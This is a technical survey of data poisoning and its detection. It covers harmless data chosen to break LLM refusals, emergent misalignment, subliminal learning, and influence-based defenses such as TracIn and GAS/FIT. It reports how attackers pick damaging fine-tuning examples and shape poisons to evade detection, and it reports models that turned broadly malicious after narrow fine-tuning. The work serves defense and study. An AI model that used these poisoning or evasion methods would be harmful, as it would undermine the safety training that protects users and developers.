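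Text that a model wrote itself is an extreme case. Suppose the model draws each token at random according to its own probabilities and then trains on the result. Each token's gradient makes that token likelier and others less likely. Averaged over all the tokens the model might have drawn, these effects cancel, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

sum of *p* × gradient of ln *p* = sum of gradients of *p* = gradient of 1 = 0

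A real dataset is a finite sample, so the cancellation is incomplete, and repeated training on the same sample gradually makes its wording more likely. But the effects should be small at first.

An experiment on chat models in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fits this account. It compared fine-tuning on human-written answers with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions. The human-written answers were harmless, but training on them made the model much more willing to produce harmful text. The model trained on its own answers was much less harmful than the one trained on human-written answers. In one case it was slightly safer after the first epoch than before fine-tuning, though safety declined a little with further training. The paper attributes the larger decline to the newness of the human-written content.

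A low average loss does not guarantee a weak effect on a language model, though. An answer contains many tokens, and a few of them can be hard while the rest are easy. Take an invented answer of 100 tokens:

| Tokens | Probability of each | Loss of each | Total of 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 4.00 |

The average loss is 0.09, so a filter that averages over tokens would classify the answer as easy. But five tokens account for about four fifths of the answer's total effect on the model. If those tokens determine whether the model refuses a request, training on the answer could greatly change the model's behavior.

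### Ordinary data that weakens safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken this behavior, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples does. This can happen without an attacker, for example when a company adapts a model to answer customers' questions. But anyone who supplies fine-tuning data could also deliberately choose harmless examples that weaken refusals.

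In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed explicitly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions and answers, then ranked the remaining examples in two ways to find those that do the most damage. One ranking compared the model's internal representation of each example with its representations of known harmful examples. The other favored examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals.

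He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training, on the 100 top-ranked examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a score of 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success rate, Alpaca | Attack success rate, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
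| 100 chosen by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| The whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The rate was 0% before fine-tuning and 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples. So the best selection of harmless Alpaca examples did at least as much damage as these harmful ones. Results varied widely between runs, especially for the examples that He and colleagues chose from Dolly using gradients.

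Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic problems. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in the random Alpaca sample as lists, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the format itself mattered. A random set of math examples from Alpaca gave 56.3%. One explanation they offer is that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually starts with an apology, but fine-tuning on lists teaches the model to start with "1." instead, and it then goes on to answer.

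This would mean that fine-tuning only has to make an existing behavior, answering, more likely than refusing, and does not have to teach the model anything harmful. *DataShield* (2026) supports this interpretation. After harmless fine-tuning, a model's internal activity still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model had become more inclined to comply.

It is unclear whether the damaging examples are easy for the model. Lists of ways to stay motivated look familiar, but He and colleagues do not report how the loss on their chosen examples compares with the loss on random ones. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that harmless examples with unusually large gradients, many of them with very short answers, do particularly severe damage to safety training, which suggests that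 some damaging examples are not easy.

A filter that discards high-loss examples might therefore remove some of the most damaging data. It could also miss long lists in which the first token is surprising but the rest are easy to predict. No one has tested either possibility by comparing losses in He and colleagues' experiments, so any claim that a loss filter would fail there is an inference. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that content filters for toxic text have nothing to detect in harmless examples.

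Defenders can use the ranking too. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples at the bottom of the gradient ranking gave an attack success rate of only 3.8%. He and colleagues also ranked GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Fine-tuning on the top 100 problems gave an attack success rate of 53.4% and an accuracy of 21.0% on new problems, compared with 19.4% and 19.2% for the bottom 100. A developer who has some harmful examples for comparison could avoid much of the damage while losing little mathematical ability.

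### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning weakened refusals in these experiments, but it can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice and expressed hostile views in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow to broad bad behavior is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that the model acts against what its developers and users want.

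*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two of the controls in that study. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure answers in the teaching dataset were identical to those in the original one, so what the models learned depended on whether the user had asked for the flaws as well as on the code itself.

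Giordani recorded the loss on every token of each of these matching answers, using a model that had not yet trained on insecure code. He then subtracted an average and compared the resulting patterns. Patterns from the same dataset tended to resemble each other, while patterns from different datasets were unrelated or opposed. Gradients behaved similarly. The subtraction may have produced some of the opposition, since values on either side of a shared average have opposite signs. The comparison also leaves out the overall level of the loss. Two answers can have different patterns but the same average loss, so the result does not show whether a filter based on average loss would remove the insecure code.

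Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens safety training and lets behavior from before that training return. In one test, the safety-trained model gave a low probability to an answer in which a model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave that answer a much higher probability, close to that of the original model before any safety training.

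A broader comparison supports this only in part. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, scored the harmlessness of answers from fine-tuned models and from the pretrained models behind them. Across 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behavior, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.3 on average. Questions on which a pretrained model scored badly were somewhat more likely to get harmful answers after fine-tuning, but the scores usually differed too much for fine-tuning to have simply restored the pretrained model's behavior.

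Zhang and colleagues also found that, in most cases, models became more misaligned as their loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules while fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice, looking for one that would teach the model the advice without making it broadly misaligned. None gave meaningfully better behavior at a similar or lower loss. Stopping training early would presumably reduce the misalignment, as it weakened Wan and colleagues' James Bond attack, but only because the model would learn less of the data.

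*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes research which found that a broadly misaligned model is a more stable solution than a narrowly misaligned one and reaches a lower loss. This may be why the narrow lesson is hard to learn alone, since gradient descent would tend to find the broad solution even though the examples require only the narrow one.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare the loss on harmful examples with the loss on clean ones at the same point in training, which is the comparison a filter depends on. A falling loss over a whole run shows how well a model has fitted its data by the end, so these results don't establish that the harmful examples have a low loss.

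The same caution applies to a finding about task difficulty. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small language model on artificial tasks, each with two possible rules for the answer, such as reporting the last item in a sequence or reporting the first. They treated one rule as aligned and trained the model to follow it on every topic. Then they fine-tuned the model to follow the other rule on a single topic and measured how far the change spread to the other topics.

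The change spread further for tasks the model had learned well. This relation was strong but rests on only six tasks. It weakened but did not disappear when Askin and colleagues accounted for how thoroughly the model had changed on the training topic. They suggest that a model handles a well-learned task similarly on every topic, so changing its behavior on one topic changes it on the others.

In this experiment, a poison isn't necessarily easy to learn just because the model finds the task easy. If the model follows the aligned rule 95% of the time before fine-tuning, any answer that follows the other rule has a probability of at most 0.05, and so a total loss of at least 3.0. The better the model knows the task, the more surprising the misaligned answer should be, and the more likely a high-loss filter would be to flag it at the start.

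Earlier exposure to the misaligned rule can make it less surprising to the model. Askin and colleagues varied how often the rule appeared in pretraining, from 32.5% of the examples to all of them. As that share rose, the spread to other topics increased from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task, but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. Earlier exposure can thus make later fine-tuning more damaging, at least on harder tasks.

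### Subliminal learning

Insecure code at least contains flaws that an expert could find. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) sets out the usual experiment:

1. Tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it for sequences of numbers.
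2. Discard any output that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining sequences without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student may then name cats much more often. A student can also inherit misalignment from a misaligned teacher this way. The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, and even then it is unreliable. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two students from the Llama 3 family hardly changed. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

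Research on the mechanism suggests that the student copies a shift in the teacher's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a single direction in that activity that accounts for the trait. Removing it from the trained student removed nearly all of the effect. When the researchers pushed a teacher's activity along such a direction, students trained on its numbers named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the numbers do not carry the trait through their meaning. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another.

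The sequences are hard to tell from ordinary ones. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers had a ROC-AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. However, the data as a whole contains a recoverable signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a search method that approximately reconstructed the teacher's instructions from the sequences, even when training on them did not change the student.

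A simple relation suggests what a loss filter would see. On text that the teacher wrote, the student's average loss is

teacher's average loss + difference between their predictions

The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. An instruction to love cats probably changes the teacher's predictions about numbers very little. If so, the student's loss on the teacher's numbers should be close to its loss on ordinary numbers, and a loss filter should have trouble separating them. The ROC-AUC of 0.53 makes this prediction from the formula more plausible, but it measures what one classifier could learn from the sequences, not the student's loss on them.

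The trait may also depend on only a few tokens. Askin and colleagues cite earlier work that found the transfer relies on a small set of positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. An average over the whole sequence would mostly hide these tokens, as it hides the five difficult tokens in the invented answer above.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related poison worked across several model families and survived all eleven data-level defenses tested, none of which ranked examples by loss.

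Misalignment can pass even to a student model that trains only on its own writing. Askin and colleagues had a student answer harmless questions while a misaligned teacher scored each token. Training then made tokens more likely if the teacher gave them a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave them a lower one. With a Llama model, this raised the average share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 67.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on answers written by the teacher raised it to 57.6%. The shares were lower when the questions were math problems, at 24.5% and 25.6% respectively.

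This method gets around the limit on easy examples because the training signal comes from the teacher's scores. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.3. The student's ordinary loss is only 0.11, but the gap between the two log probabilities is 1.10, and training pushes the student to close it. But the attacker would have to control the teacher, which goes beyond data poisoning. In a separate test, Askin and colleagues filtered out the 15% to 20% of the student's answers that another model flagged, and the student became just as misaligned.

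## Influence estimates and why they also overlook low-loss examples

A loss filter tests whether an example looks odd. Data attribution tests something else, which is whether an example helped cause a particular behavior.

Data attribution starts from a target, such as a test picture of a cat with a red square that a model classifies as a dog, and estimates how much each training picture contributed to that answer. The only hairless cat in the dataset may have a very high loss but nothing to do with the red square, while a poison with an ordinary loss curve may be largely responsible for the answer. However, the defender needs a target or some way of finding one.

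The most direct test of a training example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model, and see whether the model becomes less likely to classify the target as a dog. Testing every picture in a dataset of 50,000 this way would take 50,000 training runs. Influence estimates approximate the result using gradients from a single run, but the usual estimates give low scores to examples with low loss, so they can miss the same poisons as a filter that flags high-loss examples.

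### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to machine learning. In what follows, *n* is the number of training examples, *g* is the gradient of the loss on one training example, and *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss on the target, with the answer the model gave counted as correct. The derivation has four steps:

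1. Suppose training has found the parameters with the lowest possible average loss. The gradients of all the training examples then add up to zero. Each example pulls the parameters its own way, and the pulls balance.
2. If the defender removes one example, its pull disappears and the parameters move until the remaining pulls balance again.
3. The distance they move depends on how strongly the other examples resist. The Hessian, *H*, measures this resistance. It is a table of second derivatives that gives the rate at which each entry of the average gradient changes as each parameter changes. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a pull into a movement, so the parameters shift by about *H*⁻¹*g* / *n*.
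4. Multiplying this shift by the target's gradient gives the change in the target's loss.

The result is

influence = (*g*ₜ · *H*⁻¹*g*) / *n*

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. A positive influence means that the target's loss would rise without the example, so the example supported the model's answer.

With one parameter, the formula needs no matrices. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, *g* is −0.5, *H* is 0.25 and *g*ₜ is −0.4. Removing the example shifts the parameter by −0.5 / 0.25 / 1,000 = −0.002. The target's loss then increases by −0.4 × −0.002 = 0.0008.

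A model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by directly computing its product with a vector. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining.

The derivation assumes that the average loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks meet neither condition. Koh and Liang found that the estimates still gave useful information about a small network, but this does not establish whether they are reliable for large language models.

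### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, a method that doesn't use the Hessian. TracIn tracks the target's loss during training and attributes each decrease to the example the model was training on at the time.

If the learning rate at step *t* is η, training on an example changes the parameters by −η*g*. For a small step, the target's loss therefore falls by about η(*g* · *g*ₜ). TracIn adds this up over every step that used the example:

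TracIn = sum over steps of η × (*g* · *g*ₜ)

Both gradients change as the model learns, so each term uses the gradients from its own training step. If the model trains on one example at a time and TracIn uses the exact change in loss at each step, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the target's loss.

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that training on one example at a time would be far too slow. With batches, Pruthi and colleagues divide the credit according to each example's gradient. They also propose TracInCP, a version that needs less compute. It scores every training example at a few saved checkpoints, as if the model had trained on it at each one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

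Pruthi and colleagues tested TracInCP by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranking the images by each image's influence on itself. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two other methods, including influence functions. TracInCP computes self-influence from the squared length of an example's gradient, and wrong labels usually produce long gradients, so ranking by self-influence is much like ranking by loss. This result therefore isn't evidence that TracIn finds easily learned poisons.

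### The low-loss penalty

Hard training examples also tend to dominate influence rankings when influence is measured on a different image. When Pruthi and colleagues looked for the training examples that most affected particular predictions, they left out misclassified examples because a few of them strongly affected many different targets. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also notes that outliers with large gradients get inflated influence scores.

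Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe the other side of this problem, which they call the low-loss penalty. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient on an example is the product of two parts:

gradient = (change in loss per change in output) × (change in output per change in parameters)

Influence functions and TracIn both multiply by the training example's gradient. That gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output (the logit), times the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. For a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss, the first of these has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the listed label, so both scores shrink as *p* rises. The same factor weakens a trigger on correctly labeled pictures.

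Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that, for a model with a single output, a lower loss always means a smaller first part if the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps increasing as the output increases. The loss must also either always fall as the output rises or be symmetric around zero. If it always falls, its slope is negative and gets closer to zero as the output rises, so a lower loss means a higher output and a flatter slope. In the symmetric case, the same reasoning applies to each half of the curve.

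The theorem covers the usual loss for two classes and the squared error. With three or more classes, the first part of the gradient can be shorter even when the loss is higher. If the correct class has a probability of 0.51 and a single wrong class has the other 0.49, the first part has a length of 0.69. If the correct class has 0.50 and two wrong classes have 0.25 each, the loss is slightly higher but the length is only 0.61. The theorem also doesn't cover the second part of the gradient, which can also differ between examples. Still, loss and gradient length rose and fell closely together in Hammoudeh and Lowd's measurements.

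An invented example shows how the penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose a two-class model represents each picture as a vector of length 1. Each example's training gradient then has length 1 − *p*. Let the similarity be 1 if the example's gradient points the same way as the target's, and 0 if the two are unrelated. At any one checkpoint, the learning rate and the length of the target's gradient are the same for all training examples, so the ranking depends only on (1 − *p*) × similarity.

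| Example | *p* | Similarity to target | Ordinary score | Score without gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, late checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Poison, late checkpoint | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Poison, early checkpoint | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

At the late checkpoint, the poison ranks below a clean picture that has little to do with the target. An influence function uses only the final model, so it gives the same ranking. TracIn also includes the early checkpoint, which can put the poison ahead, but adding more late checkpoints may reverse this. Assume that the clean picture stays at 0.60, that all checkpoints count equally, and that the poison is at 0.50 only at the first. With 10 checkpoints, the poison's total is 0.53 and the clean picture's is 0.40. With 20, the totals are 0.62 and 0.80, so the poison ranks lower again.

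Defenses still rely on the size of the influence. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defense for models that summarize text, estimates each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents. It treats the 20% with the largest absolute values as suspects, on the assumption that poisons have unusually large influence. A poison with a very small gradient may not reach the top 20%, particularly if it affects only documents that contain a trigger.

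### An easy test that influence estimates failed

Hammoudeh and Lowd designed a test in which it was obvious which training examples caused a prediction. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, all labeled "airplane", to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros made predictions close to chance on new zeros, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane. The added zeros, taken together, were clearly responsible for the airplane predictions.

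They trained 30 networks from different random starting points and, for each one, estimated which training examples had influenced its answer to a randomly chosen zero from the test set. They tried influence functions, TracIn, TracInCP, and a method that considers only the network's last layer. None of the four consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked frogs, which have the opposite label, highest.

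The networks learned the zeros so easily that, for most of training, the typical loss on a zero was several orders of magnitude below that on a CIFAR-10 picture. TracIn and TracInCP did better than the two methods that used only the final model because they included points in training when the zeros still had a high loss.

Although TracInCP is the cruder approximation, it also beat TracIn. In the third epoch alone, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. TracIn assigned much more influence to zeros that appeared early in the epoch than to nearly identical ones that appeared later. TracInCP scores all of them at the same checkpoints, so their order matters less.

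When Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the effect of gradient length, all four methods consistently ranked zeros in the top five. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every poison ranks above every clean example, rose up to 25-fold.

An earlier experiment, however, suggests that the low-loss penalty is partly justified. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten ones from sevens, then left the training loss out of the influence formula. The altered formula overestimated the influence of many training examples that had almost none.

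The two results are compatible. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example. Removing one of the 150 zeros leaves 149 others that teach the network the same rule, so a score near zero is correct. But even an accurate score for a single zero is misleading to a defender, who wants to know which examples together caused the behavior.

### Renormalized influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to divide each gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

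GAS = sum over checkpoints of η × (*g* · *g*ₜ) / (|*g*| × |*g*ₜ|)

Here |*g*| and |*g*ₜ| are the lengths of the two gradients. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al.) uses the same fraction as a measure of alignment to build poisons. Dividing by |*g*| removes the penalty on easy training examples. The target's gradient is often longest early in training, before the model's prediction stabilizes, so one early checkpoint could dominate the total if we didn't also divide by |*g*ₜ|.

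Dividing the whole gradient by a single length may still hide the influence of some layers. In a network that Hammoudeh and Lowd examined, the first and last layers held only 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient. A backdoor that mainly affected the middle layers would hardly show up in the influence estimate. Their layerwise version therefore divides each layer's part of the gradient by that part's length, so that every layer counts equally.

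The correction also helped on clean data. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose a test picture, removed the training pictures that each method ranked most influential, and retrained. On average, the network misclassified the test picture at least as often when they used the renormalized scores as when they used the original ones. This is good evidence that the renormalized scores can be used to find groups of examples that matter, because the experiment measures the effect of removing the whole group.

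Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had already proposed a similar correction for influence functions. They wanted to explain predictions to users, and the usual influence scores kept returning the same mislabeled or unusual examples. Their method looks for the examples that most affect one prediction for a given amount of change to the model as a whole. One version divides the absolute influence by the size of the change in the parameters:

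relative influence = |*g*ₜ · *H*⁻¹*g*| / |*H*⁻¹*g*|

A second version limits the expected change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters.

Barshan and colleagues used influence functions and a corrected version, RelatIF, to pick the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Influence functions selected only 4,869 different training images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. RelatIF selected 26,430, with an average probability of 0.928, so the correction brought up many more examples that the model had already fitted.

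But those examples also mattered less individually. In a test on handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 test inputs and retrained. The parameters changed about a tenth as much when RelatIF had picked the example. This was intended, since RelatIF is meant to avoid examples that affect the whole model. It also means that a high relative score doesn't prove that removing the example would change anything.

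RelatIF needs a separate inverse-Hessian calculation for every training example. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider this intractable and argue that Barshan and colleagues could apply RelatIF only to training sets of a few hundred examples. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that approximations can make it usable on much larger sets. GAS is still much simpler to compute, and it uses the whole training run instead of just the final model.

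### Finding a target that nobody has reported

A defender may already have a target, for example because a user has reported a strange answer. Otherwise, the defender has to look for one. Hammoudeh and Lowd's framework for this, FIT, relies on a difference between targets and ordinary inputs. Many training examples usually have a weak influence on an ordinary prediction, but a small group of poisons that has changed a prediction should have an unusually strong influence on it.

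FIT works as follows:

1. For each test input that the defender is worried about, compute the GAS score of every training example.
2. Subtract the median score and divide by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort.
3. Take a high-ranking score, such as the tenth largest. If even that one is extreme, the input has a heavy upper tail, meaning that an unusual number of training examples influence it strongly.
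4. Rank the test inputs by this number and treat the top one as a likely target.
5. Remove the training examples with extreme scores for that target, retrain, and repeat until the model changes its answer.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on four published attacks. In the speech attack, a burst of white noise made the model classify a spoken digit as the next one up. The image backdoor used altered pixels or a faint pattern. The text attack changed the model's classification of a particular film review, and the clean-label image attack did the same for a particular picture. The table gives average results for GAS with a known target.

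| Attack | Success rate before | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poisoning | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

The attack always failed on the chosen target afterward, because the procedure stops only when that target's label changes. It is more informative that the defense removed little clean data and also weakened the attack on other inputs with the same trigger. After the defender cleaned the data using one speech target, the attack worked on only 4.7% of all targets. For the image backdoor, it worked on 11.9%, or 6.7% with the layerwise version.

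Renormalization made the largest difference in the text attack, which hid 50 poisons among about 67,000 examples. Across eight film reviews, the average area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.985 and 1 for GAS, 0.009 to 0.628 for TracInCP, and at most 0.007 for influence functions. In the clean-label image attack, GAS scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on four pairs of classes, compared with 0.46 to 0.60 for TracInCP.

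FIT was also nearly perfect at finding unknown targets for the two backdoors and the text attack, and it ranked the true target first about three times in four for the clean-label image attack. These results depend on the target being among the inputs the defender checks, so FIT can't find a backdoor's target if none of those inputs contain the trigger.

The search takes a lot of computation, which grows with the product of the numbers of parameters, training examples, checkpoints and test inputs. For the 125-million-parameter text model, Hammoudeh and Lowd first ranked the test inputs roughly, using very few checkpoints, then ran the full calculation only on the most suspicious inputs.

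### Attackers who know about the defense

Hammoudeh and Lowd list three cases where FIT may fail. There may be too few poisons to produce a heavy tail, or so many (around 10% of the data) that they no longer stand out. The poisons may also have no more influence on the target than clean examples do.

To test the last case, they let an attacker choose which pictures to alter. The attacker trained a substitute model, computed GAS scores for 2,000 candidate pictures with the trigger, and used the 150 that seemed least influential. The area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.997 to 0.925 or 0.940, depending on the substitute model. The attacker even knew the random values that the victim's training would start from.

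A stronger attacker altered the clean-label image poisons to both change the target's label and lower the poisons' GAS scores. This reduced the area under the curve from 0.73 to 0.68. FIT's average ranking of the true target worsened from 1.16 to 1.28, where 1 is perfect.

However, optimizing against GAS takes a lot of memory, so Hammoudeh and Lowd had to use only 40 poisons and four checkpoints, which alone cut the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. An attacker with more memory might hide the poisons more effectively. But putting more weight on hiding them also made the attack less successful. It succeeded 63.1% of the time with a small weight on lowering the GAS score, 50.0% with double that weight, and 4.8% with ten times that weight.

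Attackers can also exploit FIT to make a defender delete clean data. In one test, the poisons taught a model to label cars as dogs when the pictures contained a trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd then added the same trigger to test pictures of real dogs. The model correctly labeled them as dogs, but the poisons strongly supported that label, so FIT could wrongly flag such a picture as a target. The procedure would then remove data until the model misclassified the dog. When this happened, it deleted between 28% and 51% of the clean data, and accuracy fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. A defender can prevent this by checking the suspected target's true label or by limiting how much data can be removed.

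### Does an effective poison have to align with its target?

Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that an attack can succeed only if the poisons align with the target at some point in training, so a method that follows all of training can detect them. The derivation of TracIn supports this for direct effects, because a small step on a poison lowers the target's loss only if their gradients point at least partly in the same direction.

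A poison could also work indirectly, by changing how the model responds to clean examples later. Suppose a model's score for the attacker's answer on the target is *a* × *b*, where *a* and *b* are parameters that both start at zero. A poison raises *a* to 1, but this doesn't change the score because *b* is still zero, so TracIn gives the poison no credit. A clean example then raises *b* to 1, which raises the score to 1. TracIn credits the clean example with the whole increase, even though the score would have stayed at zero without the poison. TracInCP might still detect the poison at a later checkpoint, but only if the poison's gradient there still points toward a larger *a*.

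So alignment isn't strictly necessary. But it is unclear whether attackers can build effective poisons of this kind in a large network, since they would have to predict how the clean data will interact with the change.

Poisons may also align with the target during only part of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared GAS over many checkpoints with GAS at only the first or the last one. For the image backdoor, the randomly initialized starting model was almost useless for finding poisons, with an area under the precision-recall curve below 0.05, while the final model reached between 0.86 and 1.00. For the clean-label image attack, the starting model was already pretrained and did better than the final one. In one pair of classes, it reached 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the final model and 0.89 for all the checkpoints together. An investigator who has only the final model may therefore miss poisons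 that aligned with the target earlier.

### Poisons that are already fitted

If the model already fits a poison before training on it, the poison's loss may be low even at TracIn's early checkpoints. In the invented example, a poison that starts at 0.99 and stays there scores 0.009 at every checkpoint. After 10 checkpoints its total is 0.09, while the clean picture's is 0.40. Renormalization gives the poison 0.9 at each checkpoint, so it would rank first.

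This assumes that the poison stays highly similar to the target. But a poison that closely resembles the target should be about as hard for the model to fit as the target paired with the attacker's answer. If the model already fits that pair, the attacker has nothing to change. Poisons that the model already fits are therefore more likely to resemble the target only in part. For example, the lists and arithmetic problems that weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiments look nothing like harmful requests. If such examples have a similarity of 0.3 and many clean examples do too, GAS can't separate the two.

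Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments don't settle this. Their zeros became easy very quickly, but the networks started from random weights and had to learn the zeros during training. The text attack and the clean-label image attack used pretrained models, but the reported results don't separate the poisons those models already fitted from the rest.

### Many weak poisons

A low score is reasonable for a single poison with a probability of 0.99. But in the invented example, 100 poisons that each score 0.009 have a combined score of 0.9, more than 20 times the clean picture's score, and a defender who ranks examples one by one does not see that total.

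Removing one member of such a group may change nothing, as with the 150 zeros, and Pruthi and colleagues make the same point about copies of an example. Adding up influence-function scores doesn't fully solve this, because removing a large group can move the parameters a long way and the usual formula is accurate only for small movements. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain this problem in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* and add a correction for larger movements. For linear models, the correction brought the estimates closer to the true effects of removing groups, but it doesn't by itself tell the defender which of the enormous number of possible groups to test.

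Renormalization avoids part of this problem because poisons that push in the same direction all get high scores, however many there are. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this with 1,000 image poisons, 10% of the data, and halved the trigger's strength to weaken each one. They then measured how well each method found the least influential tenth of the poisons. GAS still ranked them well, while the original estimators' scores generally fell to almost zero. This test used a known target. Without one, FIT may fail when poisons make up about 10% of the data.

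The poisons in this test also shared a trigger, which gave them a common direction. An attacker could instead use varied poisons that each align only slightly with the target. If each has a similarity of 0.05, their combined effect may be large, but no individual score stands out, even after renormalization.

### Noise in very small gradients

Dividing a gradient by its length keeps only its direction, which is less reliable when the gradient is small. Every computed gradient contains some error, for example from rounding. Suppose the error has length 0.001 and is at right angles to the true gradient. If the true gradient has length 0.4, the error changes its direction by less than a fifth of a degree. If the true length is 0.001, the direction is off by 45 degrees. If it is 0.0001, the computed gradient is mostly error, and its cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.1.

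Common 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to exactly 1 if it is close enough, and the gradient can then become exactly zero, which leaves it with no direction. Adding a small constant to each gradient's length before dividing by it would limit the noise, but it would also bring back part of the low-loss penalty.

The scores were still useful in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments despite this problem. GAS worked on zeros with tiny losses, and it did fairly well on the image backdoor even at the final checkpoint, where gradients are usually smallest. Pruthi and colleagues still warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy, and they recommend choosing checkpoints from when the loss is falling steadily.

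The order of the examples and the starting values also differ randomly between training runs, so an example may influence a target strongly in one run and weakly in the next. *f-INE* (2025) introduces an estimate that takes this randomness into account. In a test with training instructions biased against Joe Biden, more than 60% of the biased instructions were in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for an existing method called LESS and 20% expected from a random ranking. Removing the top fifth of the *f-INE* ranking would still have left up to 40% of the poisons in the data.

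## Attribution by retraining on subsets of the data

Influence estimates use gradients to predict the results of retraining. A defender can instead retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data. If models trained with a certain picture are more likely to classify a cat with a red square as a dog than models trained without it, the picture probably contributed to that answer. This comparison uses only the models' outputs on the target, not the training picture's loss or gradient, so the low-loss penalty doesn't apply. But the method takes thousands of training runs, and it can still miss poisons if the dataset contains more of them than the attack needs.

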